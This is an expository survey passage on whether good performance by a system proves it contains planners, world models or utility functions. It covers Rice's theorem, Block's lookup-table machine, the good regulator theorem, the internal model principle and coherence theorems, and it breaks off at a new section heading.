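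Researchers face a related problem when they look for structure with a decoder, a procedure that takes a system's internal states and returns what they are supposed to represent. A notebook listing all the moves of a chess game so far determines the best next move. A decoder that contains a chess engine can get that move from the notebook, although the notebook can't play chess. With no limit on the decoder, any system that records its inputs appears to contain a planner. A useful definition of internal structure has to limit the decoder's length and running time so that it can't compute the answer itself. Applying the same decoder to the raw inputs also helps. If it does just as well there, the system has contributed only a copy of those inputs.

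### What Rice's theorem blocks

Even if researchers agreed on a property such as "always takes the shortest route to its goal", they could not write a program that correctly tests every program for it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

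The proof shows that a tester would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can test for the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program M halts on input w, we write a program Q that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like G. If M halts, Q computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If M runs forever, Q never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Testing Q for the property would therefore determine whether M halts on w.

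This is only a limited obstacle to a structure theorem, which is a statement about all programs that reach some level. Proving it doesn't require a procedure that classifies programs one at a time. Time limits also help. If a policy must answer within a fixed number of steps and the test has a fixed length, one could in principle run the policy on every possible history, although there would usually be far too many to do this in practice.

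Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains a multiplication sign, which anyone can check by reading it. But the text of a program is a poor guide to its structure. A programmer could paste a planner into the lift table where it never runs, or scramble a working planner until nobody recognises it. Checking whether the planner ever runs would, in general, require solving the halting problem, because one can write a program that starts its planner only after M halts. We also can't say that a program has a planner whenever some program for the same function has one. Every program would then qualify, because adding an idle planner to a program doesn't change what it computes.

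A good definition of internal structure would ignore trivial rewriting but still distinguish between some programs that produce the same outputs. For sorting programs, one could look at which items they compare and in what order. Insertion sort makes the same comparisons in the same order whether it is written as a loop or recursively, even though the code looks quite different, while quicksort makes different comparisons. There is no agreed equivalent for planning. Researchers can also alter a component and see which choices change, or they can limit a program's length and running time, which rules out some mechanisms even if no one can recognise them in the code.

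### Two attempts to define an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system. A device explanation describes how the system responds to its inputs. An agent explanation describes it as pursuing a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of 1/2, which is updated by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

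They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 combinations and about 10^14 possible deterministic devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. The agent explanation was also about 98,000 times as probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

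The test uses only behaviour, so it can't establish that a system has particular internal parts. One of their examples is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Even without searching ahead, the network plays at a high level, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

Orseau and colleagues also faced a version of the decoder problem. If explanations are penalised only for their length in bits, a fixed interpreter can turn any agent explanation into a device explanation that is longer by at most the interpreter's length, however long one watches. Penalising devices for computing time as well avoids this, but then everything may look like an agent, because agent explanations are not penalised for the optimisation they use. One remedy they mention is to count the goal's length twice, giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ)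 instead of 2^(−ℓ). Whether something counts as an agent thus depends partly on how the observer penalises computation.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticised this approach because it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent, because it is optimal for stopping the water. Under their counterfactual definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock does not qualify, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

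The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, going right finds it with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that knows this will go left. The method changes the rule behind one variable at a time, keeps the others fixed, and records which rules respond. If an experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

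Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agent each belongs to, under five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every intervention, and another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. A third rules out agents that share a goal. The procedure would merge a human and a robot assistant with the same goal into one agent. Because the theorem assumes that the system is made of optimising agents, it doesn't show that good performance requires such agents.

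By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater even if someone had converted the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have made the thermostat differently for such a heater. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces.

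The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a "mechanism", meaning the rule that governs another variable. A modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them.

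A lookup table can pass a test of adaptation even when the test uses the right variables. The mouse's best choice depends only on whether it is more likely than not to slip and which side is more likely to have the cheese. A mouse that receives these two facts and looks up its move in a table with four entries adapts perfectly. Requiring adaptation amounts to testing the system in more environments, which requires a larger table but doesn't rule one out.

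### Block's machine and the reply from size

The lookup table is the standard example of capable behaviour without structure, and critics sometimes compare language models to one. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a version that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. A smaller version stores a tree with one response to each possible remark.

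Block thought this machine had the "intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had worked out every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, maintains that the machine's lack of intelligence has to do with its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He also considered adding to the definition a condition that a system must avoid exponential growth in the resources it uses. He replied that this condition already concedes that internal processing matters, and that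 it is ambiguous. It could mean that a system must postpone the explosion until the test is over, which some version of his machine might manage, or that it must avoid the explosion altogether, which people might fail to do too. A structure theorem can be consistent with the concession and avoid the ambiguity by stating a size limit in bits and a length for the test.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a Turing test must be to rule out a lookup table. He assumed that the smallest region able to hold one bit is about 10^(−35) metres across, filled the accessible universe with such regions, and rounded the total up to 10^200 bits. A table covering every possible exchange grows exponentially with the length of the exchange, so 10^200 bits are enough for only about 670 bits of conversation. At roughly one bit per character of English, that is about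 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, a five-minute test would be more than long enough. Shieber also answered Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter could store unlimited information in a small space, pointing out that current physics limits the information in a region whatever its matter is made of.

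The calculation requires the system to handle nearly any conversation, but a judge can observe only a few. Shieber solved this problem with random sampling. If a system can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles more than three-quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16). For k = 1,000, that is about 1 in 10^27. Allowing the system to fail on half of the conversations only halves the size of the table, and one more bit of conversation doubles it again.

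A large enough lookup table can copy any behaviour over a finite time, so the argument against tables has to rest on resources, not on computability alone. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) says that a system memorises if its description gets longer as the number of different outputs grows, and that it knows a subject if its description stays the same length while that number grows without limit. A multiplication table for single digits needs about 700 bits, and a larger one needs more, while the rules of long multiplication cover numbers of any length. Choi argues that because people can ask about arbitrarily large numbers, no finite rulebook that answers all their questions can be a table.

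This works well for methods like long multiplication, which we can imagine running with unlimited paper. It is less useful for a particular machine with a fixed memory, which fails once the numbers are too long. By Choi's standard, a circuit that adds numbers of up to n bits doesn't know addition, because a larger n requires a larger circuit. Block had anticipated this difficulty, pointing out that people also fail very long tests, and that to say they would pass with unlimited memory, one already needs a theory of which parts of the mind are memory and which do the processing.

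### A proof that a short program is not a table

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from Altair's fellowship programme, gives a bound for a single program and a finite test. It defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input-output pair and searches them for the right answer. The program may compress the entries, as long as each pair keeps its own place in the table.

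Suppose the program answers N different inputs correctly. As a table, it would need 2N entries, one for each input and one for each output. Let nᵢ be the number of times that entry i appears and let ℓᵢ be the length in bits of its codeword. If a string of codewords is to have only one possible reading, the lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1. Short codewords use up more of this allowance, so not every entry can have one. The total length Σ nᵢℓᵢ is smallest when ℓᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ), which gives the shortest codewords to the most common entries. The table therefore needs at least

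> Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ) = 2N × H bits,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random from the table. The code that searches and decodes the table comes on top of that. Any program shorter than this bound is not a lookup table in the post's sense.

If all the inputs and outputs are different, the bound is 2N log₂(2N). For a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are then enough, because 1,004 × log₂(1,004) ≈ 10,011. If many inputs share an output, the table compresses better and the test has to be longer. The post describes its result as a very weak selection theorem. The result has the right form, because it draws a conclusion about structure from behaviour and a limit on length, but it rules out only one particular structure.

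The bound relies on the table storing its inputs. A table can save that space by keeping its answers in a fixed order, so that each answer's position shows which input it belongs to. A reader of the post raised the related case of a table that uses a hash function to calculate the position from the input, and suggested counting distinct outputs instead.

For a policy, the cheapest uncompressed table is an ordered list of actions. Suppose each observation is a single bit and each action takes one bit to store. After t observations there are 2^t possible histories, so a complete table for T steps needs

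> 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^T = 2^(T+1) − 2 bits.

For T = 38 this is about 5.5 × 10^11 bits, and for T = 39 it is about 1.1 × 10^12. A memory of 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes, can therefore hold a complete table for at most 38 steps. With richer observations, the same memory covers far fewer steps.

| Memory | Steps with one-bit observations | Steps with one-byte observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 bits | 38 | 4 |
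| 10^15 bits | 48 | 6 |
| 10^200 bits | 663 | 83 |

By contrast, the machine that reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd needs two states, however long it runs.

These figures assume that every history can occur. In an environment that produces only a thousand histories, a table with a thousand entries per step is enough. A theorem that rules out tables by their size therefore needs a class of environments with very many histories that require an answer.

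### What a size limit leaves standing

A limit on size rules out complete tables, but it doesn't guarantee that a shorter program exists. There are 2^S ways to fill a table of S bits, and fewer than 2^(S−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. If a program within the limit succeeds at a task whose complete table would exceed it, the program must exploit some regularity in the task. We can't infer from the size limit which regularity it exploits, or how.

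The simplest kind of program left after ruling out lookup tables is a compressed table. In the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the author considers a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding that digit and looking up its square in a ten-entry table. He or she counts this as computing the function, since the program works for every number and has captured something real about the task. One commenter objected that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, and that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup. Both points seem right, which suggests that "not a lookup table" covers a wide range of programs and does not mean the same thing as "has a model".

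Collections of simple rules are also not ruled out. Block proposed a version of his own machine that would combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that reacted to keywords. The psychiatrist program could answer any sentence containing "father" with a question about the speaker's father. Block thought that the combined machine might converse about as well as most people would in a long and boring test.

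Instead of a table with 16 entries, the lift's controller can use the rule "press A if the requested floor is higher, press B if it is lower, and otherwise open the doors". This rule works in a building of any height, so it is far shorter than the table for a tall building. But a controller that follows it never predicts where a button will take the lift and never compares plans. Proving that a planner is necessary would therefore require tasks for which we can prove that no short rule of this kind succeeds.

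Block's last examples are machines that simulate a person particle by particle or neuron by neuron. They need no exponentially large table, and the same equations can simulate an hour or a decade. He argued that a particle simulator isn't intelligent, although it behaves as the person would. If intelligence requires certain parts, whether this system has them depends on the level at which one describes it. The program contains only physical laws and a starting state, while the brain it simulates presumably contains whatever model and planner the person has.

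### Where the table came from

A table that does well in a demanding environment is very unlikely to arise by chance, so something must have selected its entries. Even for the lift, choosing randomly between A and B would get all twelve cases right only once in 4,096 attempts. For the 38-step table, if every history has one correct action, the probability is 2 to the power of minus 550 billion.

Garrabrant drew on this in his 2019 post. He didn't regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to find a good one might be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. He also rejected a short program that prints every possible table. Its output includes the right table, but picking that table out takes an index as long as the table itself. He therefore allowed the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program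 to our attention. This wider version of the claim covers Block's programmers and the designers of Kenton and colleagues' thermostat.

The wider claim is more plausible but less useful to an engineer who wants to find the goals inside a neural network. If the agent was in the table's history, the table itself may contain no goals. Human engineers are also part of the history of every network they train, so the claim is true of those networks whatever is inside them.

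## Proving structure from successful control and from consistent choice

An engineer examining the inside of a finished system needs a theorem that applies to it regardless of how it came about. The oldest candidates come from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and from control theory, its engineering counterpart. Their premise is that a system successfully keeps something steady, and their conclusion is that it contains a model. A second family of theorems, from economics and statistics, derives a utility function from consistent choices. This function gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it.

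### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that regulation requires making a model. They hoped this would give neurology a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates well would then have to model its environment.

In their setup, a system has a state S, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to S with an action R, and together these determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a thermostat, S might be the weather, R the heating and Z the room's temperature. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. The outcome needn't be a good one, since a thermostat that held the room at a constant but dangerously high temperature would also be optimal.

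Alfred Harwood, a fellow in Altair's programme, explains the proof in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024). A regulator that sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. In Harwood's example there are three equally likely states. The regulator produces z₁ in two of them, and z₁ or z₃ with equal probability in the third. The outcomes then have probabilities 5/6 and 1/6 and an entropy of 0.65 bits, which falls to zero if the regulator always produces z₁.

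An optimal regulator may choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it. The regulator's action R is then a function of the system's state S, and they use "model" to mean only this function.

That result is much weaker than the claim in their title. The proof covers only optimal regulators that don't randomize unnecessarily, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged. The regulator also receives S directly, so it never has to infer the state from evidence. The function may also be constant. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives an example in which the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, although its angle carries no information about where the hole is. So the theorem doesn't even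 prove that an optimal regulator must carry information about the system it regulates.

### Making the regulator remember

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth repaired the result in two steps. First, he let the regulator see only some evidence X about the state S, and had it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, the same action is best after both. So if a regulator doesn't vary its actions unnecessarily, they depend only on the posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given what the regulator has seen. Such a regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior, but it might not actually do so.

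Wentworth wasn't sure that this step also worked for entropy. Expected utility can be maximised separately for each observation, but the entropy of Z depends on what the regulator does after all of them. Harwood proved the entropy version in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which also lets chance affect the outcome. Suppose the regulator, after seeing x, takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always took r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and entropy is concave:

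> H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

So always taking the better of the two actions does at least as well as mixing them, and does strictly better if A and B differ. The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior, because treating them differently also amounts to mixing. Harwood says explicitly that his theorem, the original theorem and Wentworth's first step constrain only behaviour. They allow any internal structure that produces the right outputs.

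Wentworth's second step does apply to the regulator's internal structure. The regulator observes X and stores information about it in a memory M. It receives its task only later, when X is no longer available.

Suppose a barometer has four possible readings, after which the chances of rain are 10%, 30%, 30% and 80%. Tomorrow someone will offer a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If the price is always 50p, the regulator should buy only after the fourth reading, so one bit of memory is enough. If the price may be either 20p or 50p, the regulator must also remember whether the chance was 10% or 30%, because a 20p ticket is worth buying at 30% but not at 10%. It never needs to distinguish the two readings that both mean 30%, so its memory needs only three states, one for each posterior.

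Suppose that for any two different posteriors, the best actions differ on some later task. To act optimally, the regulator must then form different memories from observations with different posteriors, so the posterior is a function of the memory M. If the regulator also stores as little information as possible, M is just an encoding of the posterior.

This argument resembles the one for the k-bit task, with the later task in place of the question. As in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the result is a mapping. The memory states of any optimal regulator map onto the posteriors, even if it has more states than it needs. But the model is only an estimate of the current state. A system that stores "30%" may contain no information about how weather develops or what its own actions do.

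### Cancelling a constant and cancelling a wave

Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that respond only to errors, which they considered primitive. For example, a cow's brain can raise heat production after its blood cools, but sensors in the skin can warn of a cold wind before the blood cools. In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which concerns these error-driven regulators and reaches a much stronger conclusion.

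Let e(t) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm at minute t. Half of any error fades by itself each minute, a heating and cooling unit adds u(t), and sunshine adds an unknown constant d:

> e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + u(t) + d.

A controller that reacts only to the current error, with u = −0.5e, leaves the room d degrees too warm forever. Reacting more strongly, with u = −ke, reduces the error to d/(0.5 + k), but for k of 1.5 or more the temperature swings back and forth without settling. For d = 2, the settled error is therefore always above one degree.

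The next controller has an integrator, a running total v of past errors, with v(t+1) = v(t) + e(t) and u = −0.5e − 0.25v. Starting from zero, the errors for d = 2 are 0, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.625, 0.375 and so on toward zero. As v approaches 8, u approaches −2, which exactly cancels d.

No linear controller that receives only the error can do this without an integrator. Once the error stays at zero, the controller has zero input but must keep supplying −d. With zero input, its internal state x follows x(t+1) = Fx(t) for some fixed matrix F, and its output is a combination of terms proportional to λ^t, where λ is an eigenvalue of F, with some terms possibly also multiplied by powers of t. A constant nonzero output requires λ = 1, so some part of the state must hold its value when the input is zero. The error must also be able to change that part, or it couldn't settle at the right value for each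 d. That part is an integrator, because it holds its value and accumulates its input.

If the disturbance is a sine wave with angle ω per minute, it obeys

> d(t+1) = 2cos(ω)d(t) − d(t−1).

The controller must now produce the opposite wave with no input, so F needs the eigenvalues cos ω ± i sin ω, which are those of an oscillator with the same frequency. For a wave that repeats every 12 minutes, 2cos(ω) is about 1.73. The controller must have that number built in, though the error signal can set the wave's height and timing. An oscillator with a 13-minute period would drift out of step and let the error return. If the disturbance is made of two waves, the controller needs two oscillators.

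Francis and Wonham's general statement is that the controller must contain a "suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted in Astolfi, 2021, *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*). Exogenous signals are the disturbances and the targets to follow, both of which come from outside.

### Why robustness and linearity matter

A controller that measures the sunshine d can bring the error to zero without an integrator, using u = −0.5e − d, if the unit delivers exactly what the controller requests. If the unit delivers only 90% of the request, an error of about 0.21 degrees remains for d = 2. The controller with the integrator still brings the error to zero, because v rises to about 8.9 instead of 8. Wonham (2018) therefore states the principle as two claims. Error feedback with perfect regulation implies an internal model,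 and perfect regulation that survives small changes in the controlled system implies both error feedback and an internal model. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a stabilising controller to regulate robustly. Its proof of necessity uses only target signals, so the controller needs the model even if nothing disturbs the system.

A controller for a linear system needs only a small, definite model. A linear system responds to a 12-minute wave with a 12-minute wave, and small changes to the system alter only the wave's height and timing, so one oscillator is enough for all of them. A nonlinear system may add other waves. If it squares its input, for example, the result contains a constant and a wave of twice the frequency, because sin²(ωt) = (1 − cos 2ωt)/2. Other distortions add further waves. Astolfi therefore considers controllers with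 many oscillators, possibly infinitely many. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) notes that the standard solution holds if every permitted change leaves the system linear, and that no general framework covers weaker aims, such as removing only the dominant wave.

Much of the nonlinear theory shows that an internal model is sufficient for control, but not that it is necessary. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises conditions under which engineers can build a nonlinear regulator around an internal model. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) does so for a class of systems that conventional methods can't handle. These results are useful to designers, but a structure theorem must prove that no regulator can work without an internal model.

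The linear principle shows that some combination of the controller's internal variables must evolve as the disturbance does, although that combination may be spread over many physical parts. But the controller models only the source of the disturbance. An integrator contains no information about what the heating does, so it isn't a world model. An integrator can also be extremely simple. Bacteria that follow chemical trails return to the same baseline activity after any constant change in their surroundings, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller* describes how the concentration of a single molecule can serve as the running total of errors.

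### Bayesian versions, and a rock that models the sea

Wonham and others later restated the principle without linear equations, for any system that moves between states. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind this abstract version:

- An environment evolves by itself and affects a controlled system, which exchanges signals with a controller.
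- The whole arrangement eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there.
- From then on, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole arrangement.

It follows that the environment's states map onto the controller's in a way that preserves how they change over time. Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to motivate. The third fails when a controller keeps a room within one degree of its target despite random draughts, because the controller has to keep reacting. Without the fourth, they still get a model, but of the environment, the controlled system and the controller together.

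A commenter on Harwood's explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, thought the abstract theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed and said the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Baltieri and colleagues also prove that whenever a controller has an internal model in this sense, an observer can interpret each of the controller's states as a belief about which environment states are possible, and these beliefs change as a Bayesian reasoner's would. The reasoning is degenerate, though, because the controller ignores its inputs and never learns from observations.

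Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, removed the strong assumptions. They define a good regulator as an agent for which there is a non-empty set of good joint states of agent and world that the pair never leaves once inside. When the agent is in internal state x, its belief consists of the world states that occur alongside x in this set. Beliefs update consistently if, after the agent acts and receives an input, its new belief includes every world state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the input. This condition always holds because the pair never leaves the set. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is met.

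The theorem is this general because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single belief never changes. That belief is roughly that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and treat the model as part of the observer's description, so an engineer can't use their theorem to learn whether there is anything to find inside a system.

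The abstract version of the internal model principle has a similar weakness. Thobani describes a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave either throws the rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and after that the waves no longer affect it. The rock's radioactive decay acts as a clock. Someone who knows where the rock is and whether an even or odd number of hours has passed can work out the height of the current wave. If its states are grouped suitably, the rock meets the criteria for an internal model of the sea. It resembles the object with a clock and a dial that Chalmers used against his own first definition of computation. Thobani proposes that a model must also make predictions that some agent, such as the controller itself, uses to succeed at a task.

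In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood gives the example of two accurate clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton. Each models the other by the abstract definition, but smashing one wouldn't affect the other. He also wants a theorem to cover randomness, the bad states from which a controller has to recover, and the controller's actions, since the abstract theorem doesn't require the controller to affect anything. These examples are less of a problem for the original linear theorem, because it requires the controller to drive the error to zero for every size of disturbance and for slightly different versions of the controlled system, and a rock doesn't meet that requirement.

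### How much a controller must know

A result by the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, concerns the amount of information a controller needs, whatever form it takes. Let X be a system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's action. Then

> H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ + I(X; C).

The left side is how much control reduces uncertainty about the state. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the initial state. Δ is the largest reduction that any fixed action, chosen without observing the state, could achieve from any starting distribution.

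The proof starts with only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. Because the action is fixed, it can reduce the uncertainty that remains about X, once we know the action, by at most Δ. Averaged over all actions, this remaining uncertainty is H(X) − I(X; C), so the final uncertainty is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − Δ.

Suppose a controller can flip any set of 20 switches once, and each switch starts up or down at random. Flipping a fixed set leaves the switches as random as before, so Δ = 0. To get every switch down, the controller's action must contain 20 bits of information about their starting positions. If it contains only 12, at least 8 bits of uncertainty remain about their final positions. On Thobani's sloping green, any fixed action puts the ball in the hole, so Δ is large and the controller needs no information.

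This claim is about information and, unlike the good regulator theorem, gives a quantity. But wires connecting each switch to its own flipper would satisfy the bound without memory or prediction. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

### From consistent choices to utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about consistent choice in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability, and it makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences:

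- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

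The theorem is that such an agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, for some utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The proof shows how to find the function. It gives the best outcome, say £100, a utility of 1 and the worst, say £0, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between £40 and a 60% chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace £40 with that 60% chance in any lottery, so an even chance of £40 or nothing is as good as a 30% chance of £100. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and that probability is the lottery's expected utility.

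Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem also recovers the agent's probabilities from its choices, instead of assuming that they are known. Suppose an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than if three coin tosses give one of five chosen sequences out of the eight possible, but would rather bet on six sequences than on rain. Its probability of rain then lies between 5/8 and 6/8, and more tosses narrow the range. This requires further axioms, including one that the agent, when comparing two options, ignores the cases in which they have the same result.

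The complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, begins with dominance. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and four decision rules have these expected losses:

| Rule | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

B dominates D because it loses less in both states. No rule or random mixture of rules dominates B. On a graph of the two losses, the rules and their mixtures form a convex region, and no point in it is better than B in both states. A straight line through B therefore separates the region from all the points that are better in both states. The slope of the line gives a weight to each state, and if we use these weights as prior probabilities, B has the lowest expected loss. With weights of 1/2 each, B loses 2 on average, A and C lose 2.5, and D loses 3. Under suitable conditions, every undominated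 rule is optimal for some prior.

In this example, any prior that gives state 1 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 makes B optimal, so we could not expect to find one particular prior inside a system that follows B. The system might be a lookup table, or a person following a rule of thumb.

The other two theorems have the same limit. They prove that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility, but they don't prove that it stores utilities, calculates expectations or searches through plans. We can describe the lift controller's table as minimising button presses, although it neither counts presses nor compares routes. The methods of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage recover utilities and probabilities from choices, so they support at most an information claim.

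Even the description may be empty if we can choose freely what the utilities apply to. Rohin Shah argued in a 2018 post, featured on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. The function can assign 1 to whatever history the behaviour produces and 0 to all others. Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a small theorem that avoids this by making utility depend only on the final state. In a deterministic world, some policies are then optimal only if all final states have equal value. A simple example is an agent that moves from X to Y and from Y to X when it could have stayed put each time.

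### Must an incoherent agent lose?

Writers on AI safety often cite these results as the coherence theorems. They conclude that capable systems should become utility maximisers, because any other agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objected that no theorem shows that other agents are liable to do this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies only that such an agent violates one of their axioms, and a separate argument is needed to show that the violation leads to a dominated strategy.

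Thornley mainly argues against the completeness requirement. Suppose someone has job offers in Paris and Tokyo and prefers neither, even if the Paris salary were £1,000 lower. They do prefer the full Paris salary to the reduced one. They might swap Paris for Tokyo, then Tokyo for Paris at the reduced salary, and end up worse off than they started. But they can avoid this by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, and their preferences would remain incomplete.

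The complete class theorem is about dominance, but it doesn't close this gap. It assumes that every result has a numerical loss, which already makes all results comparable.

In the forum discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter replied that the theorems Thornley discusses are real and apply to agents with a certain kind of coherence. A critic would need stronger arguments against completeness, and against other ways of showing that an agent can be led into a guaranteed loss. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating choice must be consistent in some way, and theorems of that kind clearly exist.

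Thornley seems right about the specific claim, because avoiding dominated strategies doesn't by itself require complete preferences. But this dispute matters little for a structure theorem, because even if every undominated agent behaved as a utility maximiser, we would know only its behaviour, not its internal structure.

### The missing cost

Some of these theorems set a minimum for storage or information. The barometer task needs three memory states. Cancelling a constant takes one internal number, and cancelling each wave takes two more. Setting the switches takes 20 bits of information. But none of the theorems sets a minimum for running time or program length.

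In the good regulator theorem, "simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't randomise unnecessarily. Suppose S is the product of two large primes and the outcome is good only if R is the smaller one. The theorem shows that R is a function of S. It would show the same if the regulator only had to copy S, although as far as anyone knows, factoring a large number takes vastly more computation than copying it. In Wentworth's version, the posterior over possible factors is certain as soon as the regulator sees S, because only one pair of primes fits. The theorem doesn't count the computation needed to work out that posterior.

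The theorems about choice also leave out computation. An agent that plans 20 choices between two options by checking every plan has to compare 1,048,576 plans. Another agent might make the same choices by following a short rule. Both agents satisfy the same axioms and have the same utility function, so we can't use these theorems to determine which of them would stay within a given limit on computation.

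## Proving that an agent with many goals contains a world model

The theorems about control and choice establish little about how an agent's actions affect its environment. Since 2024, researchers have proved results about recovering the true effects of actions with a recovery map, a procedure that takes an agent's policy and returns a world model. If the same map works for every sufficiently capable agent, every such agent's policy contains the information in the model.

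### Adapting to changes in the environment

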